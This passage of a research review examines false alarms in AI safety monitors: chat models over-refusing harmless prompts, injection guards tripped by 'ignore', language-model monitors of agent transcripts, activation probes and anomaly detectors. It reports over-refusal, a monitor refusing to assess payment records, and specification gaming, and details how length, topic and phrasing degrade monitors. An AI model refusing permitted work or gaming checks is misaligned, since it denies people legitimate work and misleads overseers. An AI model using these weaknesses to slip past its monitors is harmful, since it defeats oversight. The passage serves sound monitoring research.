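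On the full set, Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the harmless prompts. On a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts, Claude 2.1 refused 99.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43.8%, GPT-4o 6.7% and Llama 3.1 70B 3.0%. The subset's percentages overstate the problem, because it contains only prompts that at least three large models had already refused. Newer models usually refused fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors, but Google's refusal rate rose from 9.7% for Gemini 1.0 Pro to 88% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. All of these models are at least two years old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

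Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, which may be a more durable finding. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both rates put the models in the same order. Most models seem to have differed much more in how cautious they were than in how well they told the two kinds of prompt apart.

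Guard models are closer to monitors, because their output is a flag. *InjecGuard* (2024) examined guards meant to detect prompt injections, which often include an instruction to ignore previous instructions. Two guards, one from Meta, flagged a harmless sentence that contained the word "ignore". The paper introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words that are common in these attacks. An invented example of such a prompt is "Is it safe to ignore this compiler warning?"

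*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports NotInject results for general-purpose guards by number of trigger words per prompt. IBM's Granite flagged 1.77% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. The rates rose from 0% to 3.54% for Qwen3Guard and from 0.88% to 2.65% for WildGuard. The percentages imply 113 prompts in each group, so Granite's false alarms rose from 2 to 12. WildGuard's rose only from 1 to 3, which could easily be chance.

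Two guards, ShieldGemma and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the harmless prompts. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how many harmful requests each guard detects. ShieldGemma detected few at the strict threshold described earlier, so it may avoid false alarms partly because it flags very little.

These tests use short prompts with no agent and no actions. Röttger and colleagues also warn that their test can demonstrate a model's weaknesses but not its strengths. A model that can tell killing a Python process from killing a person may still misjudge 200 steps of authorised malware analysis.

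### Language models judging other models' work

AutoMonitor-Bench comes closer to a monitor's real task because the monitor has to judge what another model did with a request. Yang and colleagues assembled 3,010 samples in 1,505 pairs. Both samples in a pair contain the same request, but the model misbehaves in only one. In one pair, a model completes the same piece of web code twice, once safely and once in a way that lets attackers inject their own instructions. As with other matched pairs, a monitor that reacted only to the request would do no better than chance.

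The 22 models tested as monitors had miss rates from under 10% to about 70%, and their false alarm rates varied about as much. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the least misbehaviour but had above-average false alarm rates. GPT-oss-120b had the lowest false alarm rate but one of the higher miss rates. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest false alarm rate. Most of the models cost less than $10 per million output tokens, and stronger ones have since been released, so the range applies to cheap monitors from about 2025.

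The correlation between miss rate and false alarm rate was −0.54. On the line of best fit, a monitor whose miss rate is 10 percentage points lower has a false alarm rate about 4 points higher. But the correlation accounts for under a third of the variation between models. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast did comparatively well on both measures, while for many models, another model did better on both. A developer can therefore improve results by choosing a different monitor as well as by moving a threshold.

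Changing the prompt was less reliable. The researchers compared a prompt that asked only for a verdict with one that also asked the monitor to quote evidence of any misbehaviour. They gave detailed figures for four of the models:

| Monitor | Miss rate, verdict only | Miss rate, with evidence | False alarm rate, verdict only | False alarm rate, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
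| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

Asking for evidence reduced misses in all four models but greatly increased false alarms in three of them. The exception was Qwen3-14B, which had fewer of both. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ratio of detection rate to false alarm rate fell from 2.4 to 1.6, so each flag became weaker evidence of misbehaviour.

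The false alarms increased most where the text contained explicit material about misbehaviour. Yang and colleagues suggest that a monitor told to find evidence over-interprets passages that are easy to quote. Transcripts of malware analysis contain many such passages. If this explanation is right, alarming vocabulary can cause false alarms even in a monitor that never learned from a biased dataset to flag particular words.

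If a monitor flags harmful transcripts about twice as often as harmless ones, and one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, only about one flag in 500 would be correct. The false alarm rate should be lower in real work than on this benchmark, because most real requests don't come with an opportunity to misbehave. The benchmark is therefore a better guide to how monitors handle difficult cases than to how many alerts a review team should expect.

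The study also tested whether training helps, by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise insecure code. Its miss rate on insecure code fell from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%. But its miss rate on specification gaming in programming tasks, such as writing code that only appears to do the job, rose from 49% to 86%. Training on all the available data, which contained no specification gaming, still left that miss rate at 70%.

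The trained monitor's results resemble those of the football classifier, which did well on its own dataset and badly on others. Subject matter can't fully explain the monitor's results, though, because both kinds of misbehaviour occurred in code. The monitor may have learned to count code as misbehaviour only if it is insecure.

### Length as a false cue

Topic and length are among several features that can raise a monitor's score when an agent has done nothing wrong. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from AutoMonitor-Bench, tested language-model monitors on records of an agent that reads a user's email, works out how much the user owes various friends and pays them. The monitors gave each record a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

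The researchers planted four kinds of violation. The agent might pay an address one letter away from the right one, pay the wrong person for a named role, split a prohibited payment of $9,500 into smaller ones, or spend money from the wrong budget. They made a harmless version of each record by removing or reversing the violation. Then they inserted irrelevant email and file searches to lengthen the records from under 10,000 tokens to more than 50,000. Tokens are the word fragments a language model processes, and 50,000 of them are roughly 37,000 words.

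Their measure is the suspicion gap:

suspicion gap = mean score of harmful records − mean score of harmless records

A monitor that can tell harmful records from harmless ones has a large positive gap. The paper's summary reports that standard monitors scored harmless records higher than harmful ones beyond 30,000 tokens, which would make the gap negative. The more detailed account of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead describes a gap that shrank almost to zero in the longest records. A monitor's average scores don't separate harmful from harmless work when the gap is zero. If the gap is negative, a team that reviewed the highest scores first would tend to start with harmless cases.

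The monitors' performance varied even on short records. They were poor at noticing wrong recipients and misused budgets in records of any length. Performance fell most sharply with length for the misspelled address and the split payments, where the evidence is one small detail or several scattered ones. Yang and colleagues argue that a monitor defaults to high suspicion when it can't keep track of the facts in a long record.

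Length can also raise suspicion in a simpler way. A longer record contains more steps that could each look odd, so errors accumulate, as in the earlier 50-step calculation. Length can instead lower a score, depending on what the monitor has learned. In the Wikipedia data, toxic comments tended to be short, and Dixon and colleagues found that their classifier was sensitive to length.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of length. For three of the four violations, inserted material made up more than half of the longest records, so those records also had an unusual mix of actions. An agent that searches dozens of unrelated emails might appear to be snooping, although under the monitor's instructions, looking at available information was never suspicious. For the fourth violation, split payments, the inserted share stayed between 6% and 10% at every length and the gap still shrank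 sharply, which suggests that the inserted material doesn't fully explain the result.

The suspicion gap also does not reveal errors that raise all scores equally. If length added one point to every record's score, harmful or harmless, the gap would stay the same, but more harmless records would cross the threshold. The topic effect in the worked example would not show up in the gap either. To detect either effect, a developer also needs the average score of harmless records at each length and on each topic.

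The effects of length and topic may also be hard to separate. If malware investigations produce longer transcripts than web design, a monitor that is oversensitive to length will flag more of the malware transcripts and appear biased against security work. The developer might then rewrite the policy on malware instead of improving how the monitor handles long transcripts.

A "ledger" method helped with long records. One model first extracts a neutral list of the relevant facts, and a second model scores only that list. In records of more than 50,000 tokens, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion gap from about zero to more than 1.5 for most kinds of violation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weakest model tested, gained little on the harder kinds.

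### False alarms by subject

A direct test of topic-driven false alarms would take agents' transcripts on several subjects, such as malware, virology and web design, match them for length and for how harmless the actions were, and compare a monitor's false alarm rates. None of the experiments above does this. The closest breakdown by subject comes from Cui and colleagues, and it concerns chat models. It gives the share of harmless prompts in the hard subset that each model refused:

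| Model | Privacy | Illegal activity | Violence | Self-harm | Sexual content | All ten subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.2% | 93.4% | 95.9% | 94.2% | 39.2% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.7% | 44.4% | 48.5% | 30.2% | 9.1% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.6% | 46.5% | 35.1% | 39.1% | 18.9% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.6% | 6.5% | 8.1% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 6.7% |

Refusals of harmless prompts varied by subject, and the pattern differed between models. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more prompts about violence than about self-harm, while GPT-4o did the opposite. A developer who replaces one monitor with another might therefore get false alarms on different subjects. But the prompts weren't matched across subjects, so the ones about privacy may be closer to harmful requests than the ones about sex. None of the ten categories is specifically about computer security, biology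 or AI safety research.

AutoMonitor-Bench groups its monitor results by type of misbehaviour. With the verdict-only prompt, the four monitors in the earlier table wrongly flagged between 29% and 52% of the harmless responses in the category of safety and permission violations, which includes harmful requests. They flagged 14% to 25% of those in the category of sycophancy and bias, where many of the tasks are mathematics or science questions with a misleading hint. One would expect this difference if alarming requests raised suspicion regardless of the response.

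Two details complicate that reading. The harmless responses to harmful requests come from a dataset in which people chose the better of two answers. The better answer could still be somewhat harmful, so some of the recorded false alarms may have been correct. The same monitors had false alarm rates of 47% to 65% on specification gaming, where the subjects included programming, workplace safety and IT support. The researchers had planted a temptation in those samples, such as a bonus for finishing today or a grader that accepts the model's own account of its tests. In the harmless responses, the model doesn't act on the temptation, but it is still in the text the monitor reads. The monitors may therefore have been reacting to incriminating material anywhere in the transcript, and a sensitive subject is only one source of such material. That would match what Pramod and colleagues found with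 prompt injections.

The most direct sign that a subject affects a monitor of agents is that the monitor gives no score. When the agent split a large payment into smaller ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess 100% of records of up to 40,000 tokens and at least 80% of longer ones. According to Yang and colleagues in *Paranoid Monitors*, the monitor often treated the request to assess the record as a request to help with money laundering. Having one model first extract the facts in neutral language prevented these refusals, but sometimes the pattern no longer looked wrong in the neutral list, and the second model gave it a low score.

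A refusal gives no verdict, so the developer has to decide how to handle the transcript. Sending every refusal to a reviewer uses up the review budget on whichever subjects the monitor refuses to discuss. Treating refusals as harmless would have let nearly all of these split payments through.

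## Tests of activation probes on harmful and harmless requests about the same topic

An activation probe outputs only a number, so it can't refuse to assess a transcript as a language-model monitor can. It calculates that number from the internal state of the model doing the work, which might distinguish a request to analyse malware from a request to spread it better than the words alone do. Researchers have tested this with harmful and harmless requests about the same topic. Most of their tests use single requests and fairly small open models, so they are better evidence of how probes can fail than of how often they fail on agents' transcripts.

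### How to build a probe

A language model processes a request in a stack of layers, and its internal state includes a list of thousands of numbers for each token at each layer. Schwarz built the main probes in *The Entanglement Wall* in seven steps:

1. Give the model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.
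2. At one layer, reduce each request to a single list by keeping the largest value that any token has at each position.
3. Average the lists for the harmful requests, and separately average the lists for the harmless ones.
4. Subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and scale the difference to a length of 1. This is the probe's direction.
5. To score a new request, multiply each number in its list by the matching number in the direction and add up the products.
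6. Repeat for every layer, and keep the layer whose scores best separate a second set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.
7. Set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the harmful scores in that second set, so that about 95% of similar harmful requests exceed it.

In symbols, steps 4 and 5 are

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / |μ_harmful − μ_harmless|

s(x) = v · z(x)

where each μ is a class average, z(x) is the list for request x, and s(x) is its score. AdvBench and Alpaca differ in subject and phrasing as well as in harmfulness, and the direction reflects all three differences. The threshold depends only on the harmful scores, so nothing in the procedure limits the number of false alarms.

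A toy example shows what can go wrong. Imagine an internal state with only two numbers, the first high for requests about hacking and the second high for requests to do something wrong. The harmful examples are mostly about hacking and average (6, 3). The harmless ones are about everyday subjects and average (2, 0). The difference is (4, 3), which scales to a direction of (0.8, 0.6), so the probe gives more weight to the subject than to the wrongdoing. Here are its scores for the earlier malware and software-testing examples, with a threshold of 4.1, halfway between the scores of the two averages:

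| Request | Internal state | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt a malicious program for an attack | (6, 3) | 6.6 | Yes |
| Analyse the program after a break-in | (6, 0) | 4.8 | Yes, wrongly |
| Doctor a failing software test | (2, 3) | 3.4 | No, wrongly |
| Fix the software properly | (2, 0) | 1.6 | No |

The numbers in a real model's internal state aren't labeled, so a developer can't tell from the probe's direction alone how much of it reflects the topic. The developer has to test the probe on harmful and harmless requests about the same topic.

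Other probes get their direction from training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes several that Google DeepMind tested on requests for help with cyberattacks. In the simplest, training adjusts a weight for each number in the internal state to reduce errors on labelled examples, and the score is the weighted sum averaged over all tokens. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed its internal state. The best performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The work informed Google's use of probes in Gemini.

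Kramár and colleagues point out that over-flagging is hard to avoid because harmful cyber requests closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones. They therefore included **hard negatives**, harmless examples chosen because they resemble harmful ones, in their training and test data. The data they used to set the threshold had none. Schwarz's main probes were trained without hard negatives, so they are a good test of what a probe learns when the harmful and harmless examples are easy to tell apart.

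### Probes on 450 matched pairs

Schwarz used language models to draft matched pairs of requests, one asking for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work. Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand and kept 450, divided into a main set of 70 and three further sets of 120, 217 and 43. The probes came from five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The publishers of two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had altered the models to weaken their refusals.

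Schwarz first ran each probe on a broad test of 320 new AdvBench requests and the 250 harmless questions from XSTest, then applied it to the matched pairs without changing the direction or the threshold. These are the results for the main set:

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless twins flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
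| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The probes detected 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests paired with them. For the Llama probe, the ratio of detection rate to false alarm rate was about 1.01, so a flag was almost no evidence of harm on these topics. The ratio was about 1.4 for Qwen 2.5 32B, which had the fewest false alarms. The other 380 pairs gave similar results, with detection rates of 84% to 100% and false alarm rates of 47% to 100%.

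Probes on larger models had somewhat higher AUROCs, but five models from three developers are too few to establish a trend. The probe on Mistral Small 24B still flagged 68 of the 70 harmless twins.

### Why the probes could rank pairs but not set a boundary

The Llama probe scored the harmful request above its harmless counterpart in 58 of 70 pairs, but no single threshold separated harmful from harmless requests well, because the two requests in each pair share a topic. If the topic adds the same amount to both scores, that amount cancels out in comparisons within a pair but not between pairs.

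For example, suppose a probe scores two requests about malware 9 (harmful) and 7 (harmless), and two about fraud 6 (harmful) and 4 (harmless). It ranks each pair correctly, but it scores the harmless malware request above the harmful fraud request. The AUROC is therefore only 0.75, because three of the four harmful-harmless comparisons are correct. No threshold classifies all four requests correctly. A threshold of 5 would flag the harmless malware request, and a threshold of 8 would miss the harmful fraud request.

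Schwarz ran a check whose results fit this explanation. Schwarz shuffled the harmless twins within each of ten request categories, so that each harmful request had a new partner. The share of pairs in the right order fell from 83% to an average of 71% for Llama, and from 93% to 88% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The drop was larger than chance would easily explain for every model except Qwen 2.5 32B, where it was borderline. Something specific to each pair, perhaps the exact topic or the phrasing, therefore seems to have shifted the scores of both requests.

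The problem did not show up on XSTest, where the probes each flagged zero to three of the 250 harmless questions at the same thresholds. In all five models, the middle 80% of scores for the harmless twins lay entirely above the middle 80% for the XSTest questions. This is probably because many XSTest questions share a word with a harmful request but not a subject. For example, a question about killing a Python process uses a violent word but is about computing, whereas a harmless request to analyse malware has the same subject as a harmful request about malware. XSTest was also the harmless half of the broad test, so its low false alarm rate and the high AUROCs on that test are not independent evidence.

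### New thresholds and new training data

A developer who saw these results would probably try moving the threshold first. Schwarz tested this by dividing the pairs into five groups and applying to each group the threshold that worked best on the other four. Error was the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate, so a monitor that guesses would have an error of 50%. With the original thresholds, the error was 49% for Llama and 37% for Qwen 2.5 32B. New thresholds lowered these to 33% and 23%, and the errors for the other three models fell in the same range. An error of 23% could mean missing 23% of harmful requests and flagging 23% of harmless ones, which would still be far too many false alarms for most review teams.

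Schwarz uses the term "Entanglement Wall" for cases where a probe does well on a broad test but loses much of its AUROC on matched pairs and still makes many errors with a new threshold. The criteria, fixed in advance, required AUROC to fall by more than 0.10 and the remaining error to exceed 20%, both with statistical confidence. Three of the five models met all the criteria. The two Qwen models gave mixed results because their remaining error could plausibly have been below 20%.

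Schwarz also trained three other kinds of classifier for each model on the same broad data, and these raised fewer false alarms but missed many harmful requests. They included logistic regression, which learns its weights much as Google's linear probe does. The classifiers flagged at most 21% of the harmless twins but detected only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests. Schwarz treats this as another failure, which it would be for a filter that has to stop attacks, but the tradeoff could still be worthwhile for a team with a limited review budget. The logistic probe on Mistral Small 24B flagged 47 harmful requests and 5 harmless ones, so it flagged harmful requests at about nine times the rate of harmless ones, while the original probe flagged both at roughly equal rates. The ninefold ratio is uncertain because it is based on only five false alarms.

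Training on matched pairs worked much better. In the three smaller models, classifiers trained on some of the 70 pairs and tested on the rest had AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995, with average errors of 4% to 11%. On the unseen sets of 120 and 217 pairs, their AUROCs were 0.930 to 0.982. The models' internal states therefore contained information that separated the harmful requests from their harmless counterparts. The original probes missed it because they could fit their training data without it.

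It is less clear that this information represents harm. Schwarz also trained classifiers on the text alone, using counts of words and short phrases. When trained on matched pairs, these classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.955, and adding the probes' predictions brought no measurable improvement. The drafted requests evidently contain verbal cues to which request in a pair is harmful, perhaps because legitimate requests more often use words such as "analyse" or "detect". A probe that learned those cues would do well on more pairs from the same source but might do badly on requests from real security teams.

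A compromise is to train on a wider range of examples without using the matched pairs. Schwarz assembled 4,082 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. The most successful method still compared the average harmful and harmless states, but gave less weight to directions in which requests varied widely within both classes, which could reduce the influence of topic if topic is one of those directions. With thresholds set on the new collection, this method and a close variant detected 87% to 97% of harmful requests in the main set and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless twins. On the other three sets, they flagged at most 14% of the harmless twins, but detection ranged from 56% to 91%.

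That is a large improvement over flagging nearly everything, but the figures may be optimistic because Schwarz chose these two methods after seeing that they ranked the matched pairs well. The source of the improvement is also unclear, because the new probes differed from the original ones in their training data, how they combined tokens and how they formatted the request.

The labels rest on one person's judgment. As a check, Schwarz had GPT-5.6 Sol label all 900 requests without seeing the original labels, and its labels matched the originals on 94%. Leaving out the disputed pairs changed the AUROCs by at most 0.023. But the model rated only 72% of the pairs as similar in form, so some of the differences between paired requests may come from phrasing as well as the requested action.

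### Trigger words and sentence patterns

A classifier could pass the broad test without access to a model's internal state. Schwarz trained a word-count classifier on the original 200 examples, and its AUROC was 0.976 on the broad test but 0.535, close to chance, on the matched pairs. The activation probes' scores fell less on the matched pairs, so the probes captured something beyond vocabulary. Their near-perfect scores on the broad test couldn't establish this, because word counts alone were enough to score well there.

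In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated which surface features probes learn. They trained probes on the last token's state in the model's last layer, using several public sets of harmful requests and two sets of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same sources. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%.

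To separate phrasing from content, the researchers had GPT-4o "clean" the harmful requests by replacing the dangerous words with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The cleaned requests are harmless, so a probe that detected harm should have stopped flagging them. Across three models and four sets of requests, the probes' accuracy fell from about 99% to between 8% and 37%, so the probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the cleaned requests.

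Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o reword the cleaned requests so that they kept their harmless meaning but lost the original sentence pattern. Most of the false alarms disappeared:

| Model | Cleaned AdvBench requests flagged | After rewording | Cleaned HarmBench requests flagged | After rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 76% | 17% | 76% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 4% | 79% | 2% |
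| Qwen 2.5 14B | 74% | 0.2% | 64% | 0% |

Baking bread isn't a sensitive topic, so these false alarms are not topic-driven. The probes appear to have learned the typical phrasing of requests in the harmful sets. A monitor for agents could make the same mistake if all the harmful transcripts it was trained on came from one test environment with a distinctive style of instruction.

The table probably overstates the effect of sentence patterns alone, because the rewording may have removed more than the pattern. The researchers asked GPT-4o to choose harmless words that resembled the harmful ones, and their example turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Some cleaned requests may therefore have been strange enough to confuse a probe, or may have kept a trace of the original word. Rewording would tend to fix both problems.

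Trigger words had a separate effect. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions, while Schwarz's probes flagged at most 1.2%. The two studies used different tokens, layers, training sets and thresholds, and neither tested which of these differences mattered. A developer therefore can't assume that one probe's low false alarm rate on XSTest will hold for another probe.

The same learned patterns also caused probes to miss harmful requests. Probes trained on one set of harmful requests detected between 0% and 43% of the requests in two other harmful sets. For Llama 3.1 70B, the largest Llama model in the study, one probe detected 0.5% of one set and 0.4% of the other.

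Wang and colleagues argue that the models themselves understand harmfulness, because the models classified the original requests with at least 96.5% accuracy when asked directly. This comparison favours the models, because the researchers report no such results on the cleaned requests, which revealed the probes' weakness, and classifiers based on word counts also did well on the original requests.

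### Moving false alarms from one kind of prompt to another

Hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, are an obvious remedy for a probe that reacts to alarming words. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) included many of them in one of the larger comparisons of probes so far. The study covers 15 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and 38 probe readings, each a combination of a scoring method, a training set and a position in the text.

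The test set has 2,248 prompts reworded to look like the opposite class. The 1,712 harmful ones include misspelled, slangy and technical versions, requests wrapped in a persuasive justification, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The 536 harmless ones are of two kinds:

- 236 are ordinary Alpaca instructions in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 made one or two words sound violent or criminal, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". A second model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked that the request was still the same and still harmless.
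- 300 are harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrapping. One asks about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science inside a fictitious system upgrade addressed to a "privileged AI".

Mishra and colleagues used each model's own refusals as the standard, because comparing probes at their own thresholds would favor whichever one flagged the most prompts. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then compared how many harmful ones it caught. The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones.

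On ordinary prompts, all the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998. On the reworded prompts, these were typical results for probes that read the internal state at the end of the user's request, alongside classifiers that used only text:

| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, a published probe | 0.62 | 23% |
| Linear probe, 2,000 training examples per class | 0.81 | 32% |
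| Word-count classifier, 2,000 per class | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier, 2,000 per class | 0.79 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, a guard model | 0.81 | 40% |
| The model's own refusals | not applicable | 32% |

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a separate, small model computes to represent a sentence's meaning. Latent Guard had only 100 examples per class, but giving it 2,000 raised its AUROC only to 0.65, still below the word-count classifier's. The linear probe roughly matched the embedding classifier, so reading the monitored model's internal state added little on this test beyond what a small text classifier could provide.

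Probes that read the last token before the model's reply did better. Latent Guard caught 44% of the harmful prompts there, but the gain seems to come from anticipating the model's refusal. To test this, the researchers took the prompts on which two models, A and B, behaved differently. Let π(A, B) be the AUROC with which A's probe separates the prompts A refused from those it answered. They calculated

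Π = π(A, B) + π(B, A) − 1

Π would be 0 if both probes gave each prompt the same score, because any ranking that fitted model A's refusals would fit model B's equally badly. A positive value means each probe follows its own model's decisions. On a separate set of 1,048 prompts, Latent Guard's Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. A direct measure of how likely the model was to begin with a refusal had a Π of 0.45.

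The two positions can therefore produce different false alarms on the same text. In one harmless prompt, the user asks for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. When Llama 3 8B answered it, Latent Guard flagged the prompt only at the end of the request, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma 3 12B refused the prompt, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the position just before the reply, repeating the model's mistake. A probe at that second position would also be a poor check on an untrusted model, because it can't catch a harmful request that the model has no tendency to refuse.

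The hard negatives did help with alarming words. Of the 2,000 harmless training examples, 1,573 came from benchmarks of innocent requests that models tend to refuse. The researchers used only the 236 alarming prompts to set the linear probe's threshold, so that it flagged as many of them as the model refused, typically 4%. At that threshold, the probe caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the model refused. An embedding classifier trained on the same examples gained only 3 points, so here the model's internal state held useful information that the embeddings lacked.

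But at that threshold, the linear probe flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, of which the model refused only 4%. A more complex probe flagged 65%. When the researchers set the threshold on the jailbreak-style prompts instead, the linear probe caught 8 percentage points fewer of the harmful prompts than the model's refusals did. The training had lowered the scores of harmless prompts with alarming words but not those of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, so the false alarms moved from the first group to the second.

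A developer who tests a probe only on harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary could easily underestimate its false alarm rate. Suppose one in ten harmless prompts in actual use has jailbreak-style wrapping and the rest resemble the test prompts. The developer would expect a false alarm rate of 4%, but the actual rate would be 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 59%, or 9.5%. The wrapped prompts would cause about 62% of the false alarms. Researchers who test models against jailbreaks would be among the people flagged.

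These percentages are approximate because few flagged prompts determine the threshold. For a typical model, there are about 24 when all 536 harmless prompts are used, and fewer when only the alarming set is used. Models wrote and checked the alarming prompts, and when the researchers read ten of them, about two were weak examples.

### A probe trained on agents' transcripts

Every request in Schwarz's main set fits within 64 tokens, whereas an agent's transcript can run to tens of thousands. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) provide evidence closer to agent monitoring in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They built a probe for Beam, a Reflection AI model with about 501 billion parameters. The probe scores every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation, so each score reflects what came before.

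The probe was also trained on more than a million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations, most of them harmless, rather than on 100 AdvBench requests and 100 everyday ones. The data comes from deployment, outside vendors and simulated attacks. In the simulations, work with techniques such as network scanning counts as harmful only if the purpose is malicious, so the training data includes both harmful and harmless examples of the same technique.

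The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless transcripts in a validation set. On 6,282 new transcripts with a median length of about 19,000 tokens, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.4% of harmless transcripts. A text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3, with its threshold set the same way, detected 72.7% of harmful chunks. The probe did far better than Schwarz's probes, but the harmful and harmless transcripts in this test were not matched by topic.

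False alarm rates varied widely between kinds of harmless material:

| Harmless material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% |
| Simulated transcripts | 2.5% |
| Single cybersecurity requests | 5.7% |
| Transcripts from deployment | 6.9% |
| Transcripts from the vendor Handshake | 9.6% |
| Transcripts from the vendor Gray Swan | 19.3% |

The probe flagged cybersecurity requests about ten times as often as coding sessions. Length can't explain the gap, since the coding sessions ran up to a million tokens and gave the probe many more chances to raise a false alarm. The text monitor also flagged cybersecurity requests more often, at 2.9% compared with 0.03% for coding sessions. The difference in subject is the most obvious explanation, but single requests and whole sessions differ in other ways too. The Gray Swan figure is uncertain because the percentages imply only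 11 false alarms among 57 transcripts.

Harmful and harmless chunks of the same transcript are closer to a matched pair, because they usually share a subject. The probe flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in harmful transcripts, compared with 0.8% of the chunks in entirely harmless transcripts. Alfano and colleagues read some of these apparent false alarms, and many seemed to contain harmful content that the labels had missed. The true false-alarm rate is therefore lower than 21%, but they give no corrected figure.

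The labels also affected what the probe learned. The researchers trained one probe on labels for individual chunks and another on a single label for each transcript. Both could tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones. The probe trained on whole-transcript labels was slightly better at this but much worse at finding the harmful part. On users' requests, it scored about 0.64, compared with 0.90 for the probe trained on chunk labels, using a version of AUROC that counts only false alarm rates up to 10% and where chance is 0.5. A whole-transcript label does little to teach a probe to distinguish the harmful step from everything around it, including the subject. Developers who label only whole transcripts could therefore get a probe that does well on a transcript-level test but points reviewers to the wrong passages.

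The study covers users who ask an agent to help with attacks. It didn't test whether the probe would detect an agent that misbehaved on its own initiative or tried to evade monitoring. A language model produced all the labels. It left a chunk unlabelled when its answers to a series of policy questions didn't give a clear verdict, and the researchers excluded those chunks from the scoring. These are probably the cases where legitimate and malicious security work are hardest to tell apart, so the probe may make more errors on real security work than these results suggest.

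## Anomaly detectors and unusual subject matter

The classifiers and probes described so far learned from labelled examples of harm. An anomaly detector learns only from records of ordinary work, which makes it suitable for monitoring AI agents because nobody can list every form misbehaviour might take. But a record can be unusual because of its subject as well as the agent's conduct, so an agent that analyses malware at a web-design company may be flagged even if it behaves well.

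### Profiles of normal behaviour

The problem is older than language models. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, looked for break-ins by recording system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. They ran the email program sendmail on 112 test messages and stored which calls followed which within a short window. Their detector compared each new run with this profile and reported the percentage of mismatches.

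With a window of six calls, successful attacks on sendmail produced 0.3% to 4.2% mismatches. The researchers also compared ten harmless runs of other programs with the sendmail profile, and these produced 4.8% to 32.1%. The highest figure came from a command that lists the files in a folder. Every harmless run therefore looked more abnormal than every attack, probably because most of what sendmail does during an attack is still normal.

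Forrest and colleagues found this encouraging because it showed that each program has a distinctive profile, and they built a separate profile for each one. Separate profiles are harder to build for an AI agent, which may repair software in the morning and study malware in the afternoon. If one profile covers all the agent's work and most of that work is web development, a malware investigation will look anomalous, just as the file-listing command did.

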